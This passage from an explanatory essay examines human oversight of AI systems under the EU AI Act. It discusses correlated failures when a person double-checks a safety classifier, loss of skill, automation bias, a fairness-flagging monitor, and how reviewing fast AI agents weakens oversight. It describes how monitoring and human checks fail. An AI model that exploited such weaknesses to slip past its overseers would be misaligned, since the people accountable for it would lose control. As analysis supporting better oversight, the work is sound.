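All five formulas have the form p + β(1 − p), where β is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The second check removes 90% of the remaining errors if the checkers are independent, 45% if their dependence is high, and none if it is complete. The handbook writers chose the values of β by judgement. Yang and Park set out to revise the formulas for THERP, the handbook's method, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

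In Anthropic's tester study, people missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands overall and 94.8% of those the classifier missed, which gives a rough measured β of 0.62, between high and complete dependence. One of those checkers was a language model, so the figure is weak evidence about two security guards. But guards who see the same blurred image next to the same suggested name could well be highly dependent too.

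The second check can even increase the miss rate. Each guard may be less careful because a colleague also checks. If both miss 20% of false matches instead of 10%, then with high dependence the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, compared with 10% for one careful guard. To reduce the dependence, the deployer could hide the first guard's answer from the second and give them different photographs of the person.

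The rule can also block action on correct matches, since one refusal is enough. If each guard independently rejects 5% of correct matches, together they reject 9.75%. Neither guard sees the people whom the system failed to match.

### Loss of skill after regular use of AI

Article 26 requires competent overseers, but regular use of AI may reduce their competence. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, their doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

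The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the decline.

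Loss of skill is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either their skills had declined too much for the software to make up for it, or something else had also changed.

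The study covers three months and one task, so it can't show whether the decline continues or how quickly practice would reverse it. Its schedule would still be useful to deployers, because regular days without AI would give overseers practice and reveal whether their skills were declining, and a certificate from the day they started the job would do neither.

### Correcting wrong and discriminatory advice

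Skilled people can also fail to use their skill when the system offers an answer. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
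| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

Discrimination is harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis, because a single decision may look reasonable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias, but the participants' own biases still affected the results. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

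Overseers did better in a study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. A software fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The workers had details from the caller and from official records, so they could judge a case without the score. That probably helped more than a general instruction to be critical would have.

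### The case that oversight can be effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight reduces risk if the overseer meets four conditions:

- causal power: they can change the system's behaviour or its effects;
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation and the possible interventions;
- self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which a person who is exhausted or too bored to pay attention may be unable to do;
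- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

The conditions help identify why oversight failed in a particular case. The Waymo assistant in Austin had causal power but apparently didn't know enough about the scene. Uber's safety driver could have braked but wasn't watching the road.

Article 14 covers the first three conditions at least partly, but has no direct equivalent of the fourth. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the system has unfairly given some applicants low scores, the manager can correct this only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. The interviews in the hiring and lending experiment suggest that this conflict occurs in practice. An employer could reduce it by assigning oversight to someone who isn't judged on the hires.

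Better tools can improve epistemic access. In *Software doping analysis for human oversight*, Sebastian Biewer and colleagues propose a monitor that flags possible unfairness. It rests on the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. For an applicant x and a hypothetical applicant x′, the scores may differ only by an amount that depends on how different the two are:

difference in score(x, x′) ≤ f(difference between x and x′).

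Suppose an applicant receives 62 points out of 100. The monitor varies the application slightly and finds that a different postcode would raise the score to 81. If the rule allows a difference of up to 5 points for a small change, the margin is 5 − 19 = −14, and the monitor shows both versions to the overseer. This gives the overseer evidence about a particular applicant, which the participants in the hiring experiment didn't have.

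The monitor depends on someone's judgement of which applicants are similar. If the designers treat the postcode as an important difference, the same case passes. The search may also fail to find an unfair comparison. Sterz and colleagues suggest using such a tool to pick out applicants whom the system clearly evaluated fairly, so that the overseer has fewer cases to review. However, the overseer would then no longer catch any unfair evaluations the monitor missed among those applicants. A flag also helps only if the overseer is willing to act on it.

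### The case that AI agents erode oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking an agent that produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them, so they take shortcuts. For example, experienced developers assume that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed the automated tests.

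People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for it to fail. They also warn of a feedback loop, because companies can use people's responses to train later models. If a tired user approves a bad action, the next model may learn that the action was good.

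The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from chatbots and other automation, not from people who supervised agents for months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that the developers it studied did little real-time monitoring, and that much of their oversight was setting limits before the agent started and reviewing its work afterwards. Fatigue from watching an agent may matter less for such users, although the loss of practice would still affect their reviews.

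This argument is compatible with the four conditions, because an overseer can meet all of them on the first day and fail to meet them a year later. Mitchell and colleagues propose pauses in the agent's work, rotation between tasks, training to recognise fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying skill. A deployer could treat these measures as part of the "support" that Article 26 requires. However, they take working time, which companies hope to save by using agents.

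### Who is responsible when oversight fails

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should distinguish between kinds of human involvement before it assigns blame. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause and ask an outside source for an answer, and here that source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and simply stopping the program doesn't count as a result.

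| Type | What the person can do | Example: a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Only let the program finish or stop it | Accept or ignore the one proposed route |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which gives the final result | Choose between several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer real questions repeatedly, with no limit fixed in advance | Discuss when to travel, with whom and whether to go at all |

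The second type corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program makes one query and returns the answer unchanged. The third corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program can make many queries and use the answers along the way. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes uses, and ideally involved interaction, because involved interaction lets the person correct the system before it reaches a result.

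They admit that greater involvement makes it harder to assign responsibility. A court can examine a credit officer's answer to a single question at the end. But if the officer and the system exchange thirty messages, each reply influences the next, and it may be impossible to tell which one caused a wrongful refusal.

The classification helps expose oversight that cannot affect the result, but it is a poor guide to safety. Being able to stop a system is "trivial" in this theory, yet when an action is irreversible, it may be the most valuable power a person has. The theory also does not account for the fatigue of answering more questions. Computationally, twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but no person could use such a list. Some systems are also hard to classify. Chiodo and colleagues count Uber's test car as trivial monitoring, although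 the driver could change where the car went by steering and braking.

Critics of the duty have a stronger case when they warn that it could make the overseer a scapegoat. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of the victim's family. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

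Chiodo and colleagues point to British asbestos cases as a possible model for sharing liability. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could establish whose fibres caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the employers. Parliament's rule protects victims better, since they don't lose money when one of the employers is bankrupt. But if it were applied to human oversight without exceptions, an individual overseer could be liable for the full damage.

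The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, who can be fined for a breach up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even if a court can't determine whose error caused harm, it could still examine whether the company gave the overseer enough time, information and authority to prevent it.
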